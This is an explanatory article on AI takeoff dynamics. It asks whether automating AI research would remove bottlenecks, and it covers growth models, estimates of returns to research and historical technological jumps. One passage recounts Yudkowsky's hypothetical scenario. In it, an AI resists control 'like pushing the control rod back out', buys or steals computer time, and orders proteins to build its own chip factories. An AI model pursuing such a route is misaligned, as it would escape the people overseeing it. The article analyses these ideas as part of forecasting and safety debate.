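# AI takeoff dynamics: whether automating AI research removes bottlenecks and speeds up capability growth

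## What takeoff means and how its speed is described

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The study of takeoff dynamics asks whether that growth takes decades or weeks, and whether ability climbs steadily or jumps. The subject was speculative for a long time, but it became practical when AI companies began giving AI systems a growing share of the research that produces the next systems. If better AI speeds up this research, and faster research produces better AI sooner, progress might keep accelerating.

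Whether automating AI research would speed up capability growth depends on bottlenecks. A bottleneck is an input or step that limits a whole process, so that improving the other inputs helps less and less. Some bottlenecks are internal to the AI system, such as a missing skill, poor memory or an inefficient design. Others are external, such as chips, electricity, data, money, the time an experiment takes or the permission of the people in charge. Some researchers expect that AI able to do research would remove the limits on its own progress, while others expect external or unforeseeable limits to determine the pace.

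### How AI research works

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers by running a great deal of data through the function and correcting its errors. Research on such models is a cycle that starts with an idea, such as a change to the model's design, a new source of training data or a better way to reward good answers. Researchers test the idea on small models of several sizes, where a failed trial uses little computing power, and extrapolate from the results to estimate how it would work on a large one. Promising ideas go into a large training run, which can take three months or more, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The company then deploys the finished model to customers and to its own staff, who use it to look for the next idea. Chan and colleagues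 stress that this last step can happen quickly. A company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while an improved chip has to wait for years of manufacturing and construction.

Every stage uses computing power, or compute. Training compute builds a model, experimental compute tests research ideas, and inference compute runs a finished model, including any copies that work as researchers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

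Better research reduces the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency, A, as the inverse of that compute. If a new method matches last year's model with half the compute, A has doubled. In their simplest illustration, matching GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, took 700 times less training compute in 2026 than in 2019, so A grew about 2.5-fold a year. They use threefold annual growth in their own calculations. That figure is uncertain, since other estimates they list range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year, depending on the size of the model and how much of the development process the estimate covers.

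Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a company trains a model this year with 100 units of compute. Next year it uses 400 units, in line with the growth of four to five times a year that Cunningham and colleagues report, and its algorithms are three times as efficient. Next year's run is then worth 1,200 of this year's units. If the company had used only 100 units again, the run would have been worth 300, and the threefold gain would have come from software research. Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, used effective compute to put all AI systems on one scale.

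The multiplication assumes that an algorithmic improvement helps a small model as much as a large one. Cunningham and colleagues cite contrary evidence that efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scale and 1.5 at small scale. If that is right, some apparent software progress came from having more chips, and a company with a fixed stock of chips would see less than the threefold gain.

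### Four claims inside "intelligence explosion"

The idea of a runaway loop goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity (Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term recursive self-improvement, quotes the passage in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, along with Good's conclusion that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

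At least four claims must be true for a machine that can do research to lead to the explosion that Good said would "unquestionably" follow. People who accept one of these claims often talk as if they had accepted them all.

The mildest claim is that AI helps with AI research. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for any case in which AI contributes to better AI, even if humans still do nearly all the work and even if the gains soon taper off. Hardly anyone disputes this claim, because AI systems already write much of the code at the companies that make them. It is also not very remarkable, since computer chips have long run the software that engineers use to design better chips, and Cunningham and colleagues think most technologies arguably have some kind of feedback loop.

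A stronger claim is that AI can do all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues call this R&D automatability, which they define as AI being able, on its own, to make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. An AI researcher that matched the best humans but cost a hundred times as much to run would not qualify. R&D could be automatable without anyone having been replaced, since regulation or slow adoption could keep humans in the job.

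Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human staff or training compute. Suppose the number of researchers and chips stayed at today's level while AI systems went on improving the algorithms. The acceleration would be self-sustaining if the pace of progress still kept rising. A steady pace would mean progress without acceleration, and a falling pace would mean the feedback loop was fading. Cunningham and colleagues reject Good's step from automated research straight to an explosion. Even with research fully automated, progress could slow down because new ideas become harder to find or because some other input runs short. Partial automation could also, in principle, be enough for acceleration if the rest of the loop were strong. They expect that an acceleration might come as a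 "growth spurt", which stops when the parts of the work that AI does well no longer limit overall progress.

The last claim is that years of progress fit into months. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, define an intelligence explosion this way, as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use the same term to mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. That is a property of an equation, and Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field believes it will actually happen. The first definition is better for asking what might happen in the world, because it doesn't require infinity and can be checked against a calendar. Chan and colleagues concentrate on an explosion driven by software alone, with the stock of chips roughly constant. They say this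 version requires a self-sustaining acceleration. Such an acceleration is not sufficient, as a little arithmetic shows.

### The shapes of growth

A quantity such as algorithmic efficiency might take 12 months to double for the first time. If each later doubling also takes 12 months, growth is exponential, meaning the quantity rises by the same percentage every year. If each doubling takes longer than the last, the percentage growth rate falls. If each takes less time, growth is superexponential, meaning the percentage rate keeps rising.

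| | Fading: each doubling takes a third longer | Exponential: every doubling takes the same time | Superexponential: each doubling takes a quarter less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three doublings | 12, 16 and 21.3 months | 12, 12 and 12 months | 12, 9 and 6.75 months |
| Time to reach 8 times the start | 49 months | 36 months | 28 months |
| Time to reach 16 times the start | 78 months | 48 months | 33 months |
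| Time to reach 256 times the start | 324 months | 96 months | 43 months |

The three cases are identical for the first year, and even after two years a noisy measurement might not distinguish the exponential case from the superexponential one. By month 43, the exponential quantity has grown about twelvefold, while the superexponential one has grown 256-fold and doubles every five or six weeks.

The superexponential series 12 + 9 + 6.75 + ... adds up to 48 months. Taken literally, this means infinitely many doublings would happen within four years, which mathematicians call singular growth. Ord shows that superexponential growth doesn't have to be singular. If successive doublings take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months and continue in the same pattern, each is shorter than the last, but the total time still grows without limit.

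An acceleration differs from an explosion in how quickly the doubling times shorten. With a first doubling of one year, if each later doubling takes 75 per cent as long as the one before, progress reaches ten times its original pace after eight doublings, or about three and a half years. If each takes 99 per cent as long, the acceleration is still self-sustaining, provided outside inputs stay fixed, but progress takes 90 years to reach the tenfold pace. Chan and colleagues use a figure of 76 per cent, which they derive from historical estimates of the returns to research, assuming full automation and no other bottleneck.

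### Fast is not the same as sudden

The growth in the superexponential column involves no jumps. Speed and continuity are separate properties, so a smooth takeoff can still be very fast. Scott Alexander, in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away, but skiing down would still be dangerous. Progress could also jump without staying fast, if a single discovery abruptly raised AI ability and progress then returned to its old pace.

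The standard terms have blurred this distinction. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. As the research group AI Impacts summarizes his categories, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Later writers also used "slow" to mean smooth. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a smooth takeoff may well finish at an earlier date than a sudden one, because even moderately good AI already helps build better AI. In a sudden takeoff, early systems contribute little, and progress speeds up only after the breakthrough.

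Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed the best-known test of takeoff speed in 2018. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff therefore requires growth of about 19 per cent a year for four years. At 3 per cent a year, the world economy takes more than two decades to double. AI Impacts looked for past cases in which output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. The only candidates it found were before 3000 BC, so even the Industrial Revolution was slow by this standard.

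Another LessWrong essay, *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, considers what passing the test might feel like. In its example, AI can substitute perfectly for human workers and its output triples every year, while human output stays near 100 units. AI output rises from about 1 unit to 4, 11, 33, 100 and 300. Total output grows by roughly 2 per cent in the first year, then 7, 20 and 50 per cent, and doubles in the fifth. The economy also about doubles over the four years before that final doubling. Slight growth in human output is enough to complete that earlier doubling, so this counts as a slow takeoff under the test. Yet AI made up only about 1 per cent of the economy at the start of the five years, and growth would still have looked fairly ordinary two years in.

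The example also shows a weakness of the test, since an acceleration confined to software could advance far inside a few companies before it showed up in world output. Cunningham and colleagues model a case in which progress in algorithms accelerates but economic growth does not. Davidson's yardstick is closer to a measure of ability. It is the time from AI that could do 20 per cent of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. It is based on what AI could do because actual adoption may lag.

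### Measuring ability directly

To track progress from year to year, researchers mostly rely on two measures of what AI systems can do. One is the time horizon, developed by the evaluation group METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon measures a task's difficulty rather than how long the AI works, since agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon has doubled about every 196 days over the whole record. Chan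 and colleagues put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. Growth has therefore accelerated, but staff and compute were growing too, so the faster doubling does not by itself show that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, developed by the research group Epoch AI, which combines scores on 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. A model earns a higher score by doing better on harder benchmarks, and because the index links many tests, it can compare models released too far apart for any single test to suit both. Epoch AI calls a score by itself "an abstract number", but Cunningham and colleagues give a sense of scale by noting that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. The index has no natural zero, so twice the score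 does not mean twice the capability. Algorithmic efficiency has a natural unit, the compute saved, so takeoff is usually modeled mathematically in doublings of A.

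## The argument that AI would remove its own bottlenecks, and the reply that limits cannot be foreseen

Past growth in time horizons or algorithmic efficiency does not show what will happen once AI does the research. People who expect a takeoff usually rely on an argument about bottlenecks. The rough version below combines steps from several authors.

1. AI will be able to do what human AI researchers do.
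2. Human researchers regularly find ways round bottlenecks.
3. Companies can make many copies of an AI researcher and run them at many times human speed.
4. AI researchers would therefore remove the internal bottlenecks of AI systems.
5. The improved systems would then find ways round external bottlenecks, for instance by getting more work out of each chip or by designing better chips.

If this argument is right, no bottleneck would hold AI back for long. It depends most on the step from more research effort to faster progress. Cheap, fast copies of AI systems would supply a great deal of research effort, but progress speeds up only if that effort grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems. Computer chips show how hard that can be. For decades engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a pattern called Moore's law, and got round one physical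 limit after another. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad cites an estimate that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chipmakers kept the pattern going by putting in far more people and money. Human researchers do get round bottlenecks, but doing so takes more and more effort, and AI's research ability would have to grow faster than the effort required for progress to speed up.

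### Chalmers, Yudkowsky and Bostrom on the missing premise

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He allows centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step.

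The step from AI to AI+ relies on an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve. Someone who builds AI with a learning algorithm can probably soon improve the algorithm or train the AI for longer. Copying a human brain in software would not by itself lead to AI+, because making the copy more exact would not make it more intelligent.

The step to AI++ needs a stronger assumption, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. If each generation of AI designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. But the thesis might fail, as in his example where a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even if that series went on forever without meeting a barrier,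 the total gain would be only about 21 per cent, and there would be no takeoff.

Chalmers finds the thesis plausible because small differences in design ability between people seem to have large effects. His example is Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained. He adds that the example confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent and still unable to do what Turing did. Thorstad is right that one early success cannot show that returns will continue over dozens of generations.

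Chalmers also lists what could prevent an explosion. Intelligence might have an upper limit near the human level, humans might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns might diminish. An AI's growing skill at programming might not bring other abilities with it. Finally, "defeaters" could keep systems from using the abilities they have. These include disasters, shortages of resources, lack of motivation and deliberate bans. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational.

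Most external bottlenecks, such as energy and money, therefore count as defeaters, and his conclusion holds only "absent defeaters". He notes that most feedback loops in nature stop when some resource runs out, but he expects energy to last for many generations of AI+ and AI+ to find more. He discusses this only briefly, and someone could accept all his premises and still expect a shortage of chips to determine how fast AI improves.

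Yudkowsky says more about how AI would get past external limits. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) examines what return an AI would get from using its intelligence to improve its intelligence. It begins with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction dies out if k, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron, is below 1. The pile reached a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late. Without that delay, the same k would have doubled output every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on the return.

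Yudkowsky sketches three cases for AI. In a "fizzle", returns grow only with the logarithm of the effort. A million units of work might yield an improvement worth 6 units, and reinvesting those 6 would raise the yield by less than a hundred-thousandth of a unit. In a "combustion", the return is slightly above 1 and growth resembles that of the world economy. In an "explosion", the return is well above 1 and each round of reinvestment is short.

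Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion, partly because a capable AI would look for ways round obstacles. He contrasts it with the bricks in a nuclear pile, which "will not try to shove the rod back out" when an operator inserts a control rod to absorb neutrons. In his scenario, the AI first removes internal bottlenecks through improvements that need no new factories. It rewrites its software and buys or steals time on existing computers. By the time those gains run out, it is clever enough to remove external bottlenecks by designing proteins, ordering them from laboratories by email and using them to build tiny factories that make faster processors.

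The protein story rests on many assumptions, as Yudkowsky warns. His main evidence is that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence did not become drastically harder to find, even by blind search. An AI could also use its discoveries to improve its own equivalents of brain size and neuron speed, which humans could never do. Yudkowsky calls the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and it covers only gains up to the human level.

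Bostrom's *Superintelligence* puts the same question into a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Thorstad explains optimisation power as the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance as the amount of that effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If an AI does all the design work, effort might rise in proportion to its intelligence. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance stays constant. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows by the same amount every year. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

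The ratio is true almost by definition, so the argument depends on the reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. One of Bostrom's reasons is that a system trained on a small body of text could improve quickly by reading the whole Library of Congress. A reader in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online discussion of the book, objected that AI seemed to have already used up such reserves of hardware and text, which in any case help only once. The case for speed then has to rest on an enormous rise in optimisation power. Thorstad accepts that several of Bostrom's scenarios are plausible but sees no reason to think the improvements would last. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, other scenarios, such as the suggestion that a single software insight might be enough to start an explosion, merely restate the hypothesis.

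### Why sceptics expect another bottleneck

The economist Robin Hanson, an early critic, debated the subject with Yudkowsky at length in late 2008 and again in person in 2011. Yudkowsky later paraphrased Hanson as arguing that progress comes from the whole economy, though he says Hanson has not confirmed the paraphrase. In this account, the world is full of clever people who reinvest their discoveries, yet its output has grown only roughly exponentially for decades. No single agent contributes more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, and a human-level AI would not change that. AI would raise growth gradually as it took over more of the world's mental work.

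"Gradually" can still mean very fast here, since Hanson predicted an economy that doubles every month to every year. He objected mainly to the idea that one AI project could leave everyone else behind. Yudkowsky conceded part of this objection. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared improvements, and this made him take Hanson's picture more seriously.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, comes closer to arguing from unforeseen limits. His 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* treats a mind as one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's summary that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he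 accepts that systems can improve themselves, but says that once one part improves, "suddenly another part of the system becomes a bottleneck".

Yudkowsky's response to the essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), includes a counterexample from the board game Go. Human players learn from a vast number of recorded games and from stronger opponents, and the program AlphaGo also started from recorded games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero reached a level far above any human after three days of playing against itself, without the human games that had seemed indispensable. Go is an easy case, however, because a program can play and score its practice games without waiting for anything outside the computer.

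Later sceptics tend to name particular limits. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. They sorted views of the route to automated AI research into a clear path, major obstacles and "unknown unknowns". They placed nobody in the last group, so nobody in this small, hand-picked sample clearly relied on unforeseeable limits alone. Those who saw constraints named specific ones, including compute, which came up in 11 interviews, and data, which came up in five.

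One former company researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the labs remember the objections of earlier years, which "just turned out to be false". This record counts against confident predictions of specific limits, but much less against the view that limits will emerge that nobody can foresee. On this view, any list of limits describes AI research as it works today. When AI removes those limits, the process changes, and something that never mattered before begins to hold it back. Nobody can name the new limit in advance, because nobody has worked under the conditions that would reveal it.

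Victorian shipbuilding offers an example. *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, describes how the size of British warships followed an accelerating curve that pointed to infinitely large ships in the late 1860s. Shortly before then, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the Great Eastern, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Its cargo holds apparently never filled, and when a rock tore open its hull, no dry dock in the United States was large enough for the repair. Dock size had not been a serious problem while ships were smaller. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

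This argument is about what people can know. It is weaker than the claim, implied by the title of Chollet's essay, that limits will certainly stop the growth. Anyone certain that a limit is close must know something about it. Ord notes that the limit could instead be many orders of magnitude above the starting point. Most of what people hope for or fear from a takeoff would then happen before growth reached the limit.

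### Ten unforeseen obstacles

Suppose AI research will meet ten unforeseen obstacles, and AI has a 90 per cent chance of overcoming each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of overcoming all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. An uninterrupted takeoff is then less likely than not, even though AI would probably overcome any particular obstacle. The fact that researchers solved the last problem is therefore not a good reason to assume they will solve all the next ones.

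The chances of overcoming each obstacle are probably not independent, however, because the same research ability would help with all ten. Suppose AI is equally likely to be an excellent researcher, with a 99 per cent chance of overcoming each obstacle, or a weaker one, with an 81 per cent chance. The average chance for each obstacle is still 90 per cent, but the chance of overcoming all ten rises to 51 per cent.

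Obstacles can also make each other worse. Companies can make up for a shortage of human-written data by generating more with models, but that takes compute. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* mentions guesses that data generation takes around 20 per cent of compute. In the same article, Tom Davidson expects money to overcome the data shortage, because "the market economy will find a way", while the former GovAI researcher Tom Reed expects the shortage to slow an explosion. If each of ten obstacles has a 90 per cent chance of being overcome, the chance of overcoming all ten could be anywhere from zero to 90 per cent, depending on how the outcomes are linked.

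Assuming ten obstacles is a bigger problem, because someone who says that nobody can list the obstacles has no basis for choosing that number. With three independent obstacles the chance would be 73 per cent, and with twenty it would be 12 per cent.

Failing to overcome an obstacle would not usually end growth, either. Thorstad writes that "just one bottleneck is enough to slow growth", but in his example the gain is still large. If nine-tenths of a computation becomes almost instant and the rest takes as long as before, the whole computation runs about ten times faster. He also recalls a 1960 model in which world population would become infinite by 2026. Population did not grow that fast, but it has more than doubled since 1960.

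It may be more realistic to measure obstacles by the delay they cause. If each of the ten has a 10 per cent chance of causing a one-year delay, the expected total delay is one year, whether or not the outcomes are independent. A year would matter little in a takeoff that lasts decades, but it could keep an explosion from fitting years of progress into months. Unforeseen obstacles are therefore a better argument against the most extreme forecasts than against acceleration in general.

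### What follows from not knowing

Solutions can be as hard to foresee as limits. MIRI gives the example that someone in 1517 who was shown the design of an air conditioner could not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew the relation between pressure and temperature that makes it work. Yudkowsky argues that unknown possibilities should on balance raise expectations of what a superhuman AI could do, because it would seek out the unexpectedly good opportunities and ignore the unexpectedly bad ones.

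That asymmetry is real, but it does not cover limits that affect every available route, because an AI cannot avoid those the way it can pass over a bad investment. Yudkowsky also admits to some discomfort with appealing to unknown returns, because the appeal seems "impossible to defeat" and so does not respond to evidence. The appeal to unknown limits has the same fault, since a sceptic could always say that the decisive bottleneck was still to come, however many AI had removed.

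Not knowing what the limits are therefore doesn't directly support a prediction of smooth growth. It widens the range of plausible outcomes, making an early fizzle more credible without ruling out a long acceleration. To argue for smooth growth, a sceptic also has to make a claim about what the limits are like. For example, there may be many small limits that give way at different times, so that their effects average out.

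Counting past cases gives a way to estimate the odds without knowing the mechanism. Laplace's rule of succession does this by starting with every possible success rate equally likely. After 100 failures in a row, it gives about a 1 per cent chance of success on the next attempt, but about an even chance of at least one success in the next 100. Yudkowsky reasons similarly about AI. Every advance so far has failed to start an intelligence explosion, so the next one will probably fail too, but the chance that some advance over several decades starts one is much higher. The result depends heavily on what counts as an attempt, and the rule does not account for AI's growing share of the research.

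### Past jumps in technology

AI Impacts's *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looks instead at other technologies, covering 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs. It measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a quantity had been growing by 2 a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. The investigation calls a discontinuity large if it is at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly departs from the earlier trend.

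The search turned up 88 discontinuities of ten years or more. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events caused them.

| Event | What jumped | Size in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| Great Eastern | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
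| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing, military payloads | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy by weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing, military payloads | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

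Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts treats this as a loose upper bound, because it chose trends that seemed likely to contain one. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an essay on LessWrong, estimated that about four of 50 technologies, or 8 per cent, had one, and its author thought even that might be too high. Large jumps are therefore uncommon, but not so rare that a forecaster can ignore them. The size of a jump also depends on the curve it is measured against. The Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of the accelerating curve of warship sizes.

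Two of the trends concerned AI: chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition errors from 2010 to 2012. Neither showed a sudden jump equal to even ten years of progress. None of the 38 trends involved a technology that carried out its own research, so the sample is a better guide to ordinary technical progress than to progress under the feedback loop.

Some of the jumps do show what can happen when a bottleneck is removed. Aeroplanes became faster every year after 1903, but this did not affect the transatlantic speed record until 1919, when they could first fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping. The record then jumped, reflecting years of steady gains at once. Grace thinks an observer could have predicted the similar jump from missiles, because rockets were gaining speed faster than planes and would cross the ocean as soon as their range allowed. An AI skill that is useless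 without another skill could also produce a sudden jump once AI has both.

Grace also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends changed their rate of growth sharply at some point, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. The highest superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is correct, a sudden jump in AI ability would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, even if nobody could identify which limit had been removed.

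## When better AI research compounds and when it fades

Chalmers, Yudkowsky and Bostrom all said takeoff depends on whether research ability grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems, but they had no good way to measure either. Economists have a formula that relates the two, and researchers can try to estimate its parameters from data. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe productivity growth across a whole economy, and others have since applied it to chips, farming, medicine and AI.

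### The Jones model

In the version that Chan and colleagues use, the model is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the research effort at a given moment, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ measures how much extra progress comes from adding researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect λ to be lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some problems are hard to divide among many people. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41 per cent. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a review of past estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind.

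The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate a fixed group of researchers can achieve halves each time A doubles. If β were 0, ideas would not get harder to find, and the same group could sustain exponential growth forever.

When β is above 0, steady growth requires more and more research effort. Each doubling of A multiplies the required effort by 2^(β/λ). The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β. If r is 1, effort has to double every time A doubles. If r is 0.5, it has to quadruple, and if r is 2, it has to rise by only 41 per cent.

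Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with a high r. Thorstad cites an eighteen-fold fall in chip research productivity from 1971 to 2014, which implies that research effort rose about eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in those years, so r was about 5. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives similar values of r for the cost of computing, about 7 for hardware over its history and about 5 for AI chips from 2006 to 2022, though both may be somewhat too high. Chip progress still didn't become a runaway process, because better chips didn't add engineers to the teams designing the next ones.

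### Adding the feedback loop

Once AI does all the research, better software can add researchers. If an improvement halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many, so E rises in proportion to A. If an improvement makes training more efficient, a company gets better AI researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that effective research effort rises in proportion to A in this case too, though they call the assumption "potentially questionable".

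Writing E = kA, where k is a constant, turns the growth equation into

growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

A now has two opposite effects on growth. It adds research effort, with strength λ, and uses up the easier ideas, with strength β. If λ is larger than β, which means r is above 1, the exponent is positive and every improvement raises the growth rate. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and growth stays exponential.

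Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. Suppose each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. Two researchers then need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18 after that. Progress fades because the work grows faster than the workforce. If each doubling instead takes only 50 per cent more papers than the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and efficiency in the formula becomes infinite at eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

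An r below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but the sudden arrival of many AI researchers can still cause a burst of rapid progress. In another of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and efficiency doubles in one month when AI first takes over the research. Each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, yet software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

### Ten times the pace in 17 months

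To see how quickly progress might accelerate, Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how fast software improvements alone raise training efficiency. The next three take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months, and the ninth takes around two weeks. After nine doublings, or 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks. If the formula held indefinitely, A would reach infinity about two months later.

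The result is sensitive to the starting pace. A doubling time of 4.5 months means efficiency rises more than sixfold a year, compared with the threefold growth that Cunningham and colleagues use. At threefold growth, the first doubling takes 7.6 months, and the tenfold pace arrives after about 29 months instead of 17.

The example may also start too slowly, because it assumes that AI researchers begin at the pace human researchers have already reached. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of at least millions of researchers. Its chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, and AI agents have used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that allow a human eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, which they say could be ten times too high or too low. This assumes that expert-level AI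 researchers need no more computing power than today's systems. Forethought guesses that so much extra labour might cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two.

The calculation also assumes that r stays at 1.39 while A grows 512-fold. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits, and nobody knows how far away those limits are. Human researchers have already achieved a larger gain, cutting the compute needed to match GPT-2 700-fold without running out of ideas, but they had a growing supply of chips. A further 512-fold gain may not be possible, especially with a fixed stock of chips.

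### How researchers have estimated r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity in the United States grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent, which gives an r of about 0.27. The data come from a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on whether ideas are getting harder to find. They measured effort as spending on intellectual property divided by the earnings of college-educated men, and they put r at 0.32, assuming that λ is 1. If r is 0.32, each doubling of productivity takes almost nine times the research effort of the last, so an AI workforce that only doubled with each doubling of A would quickly fall short.

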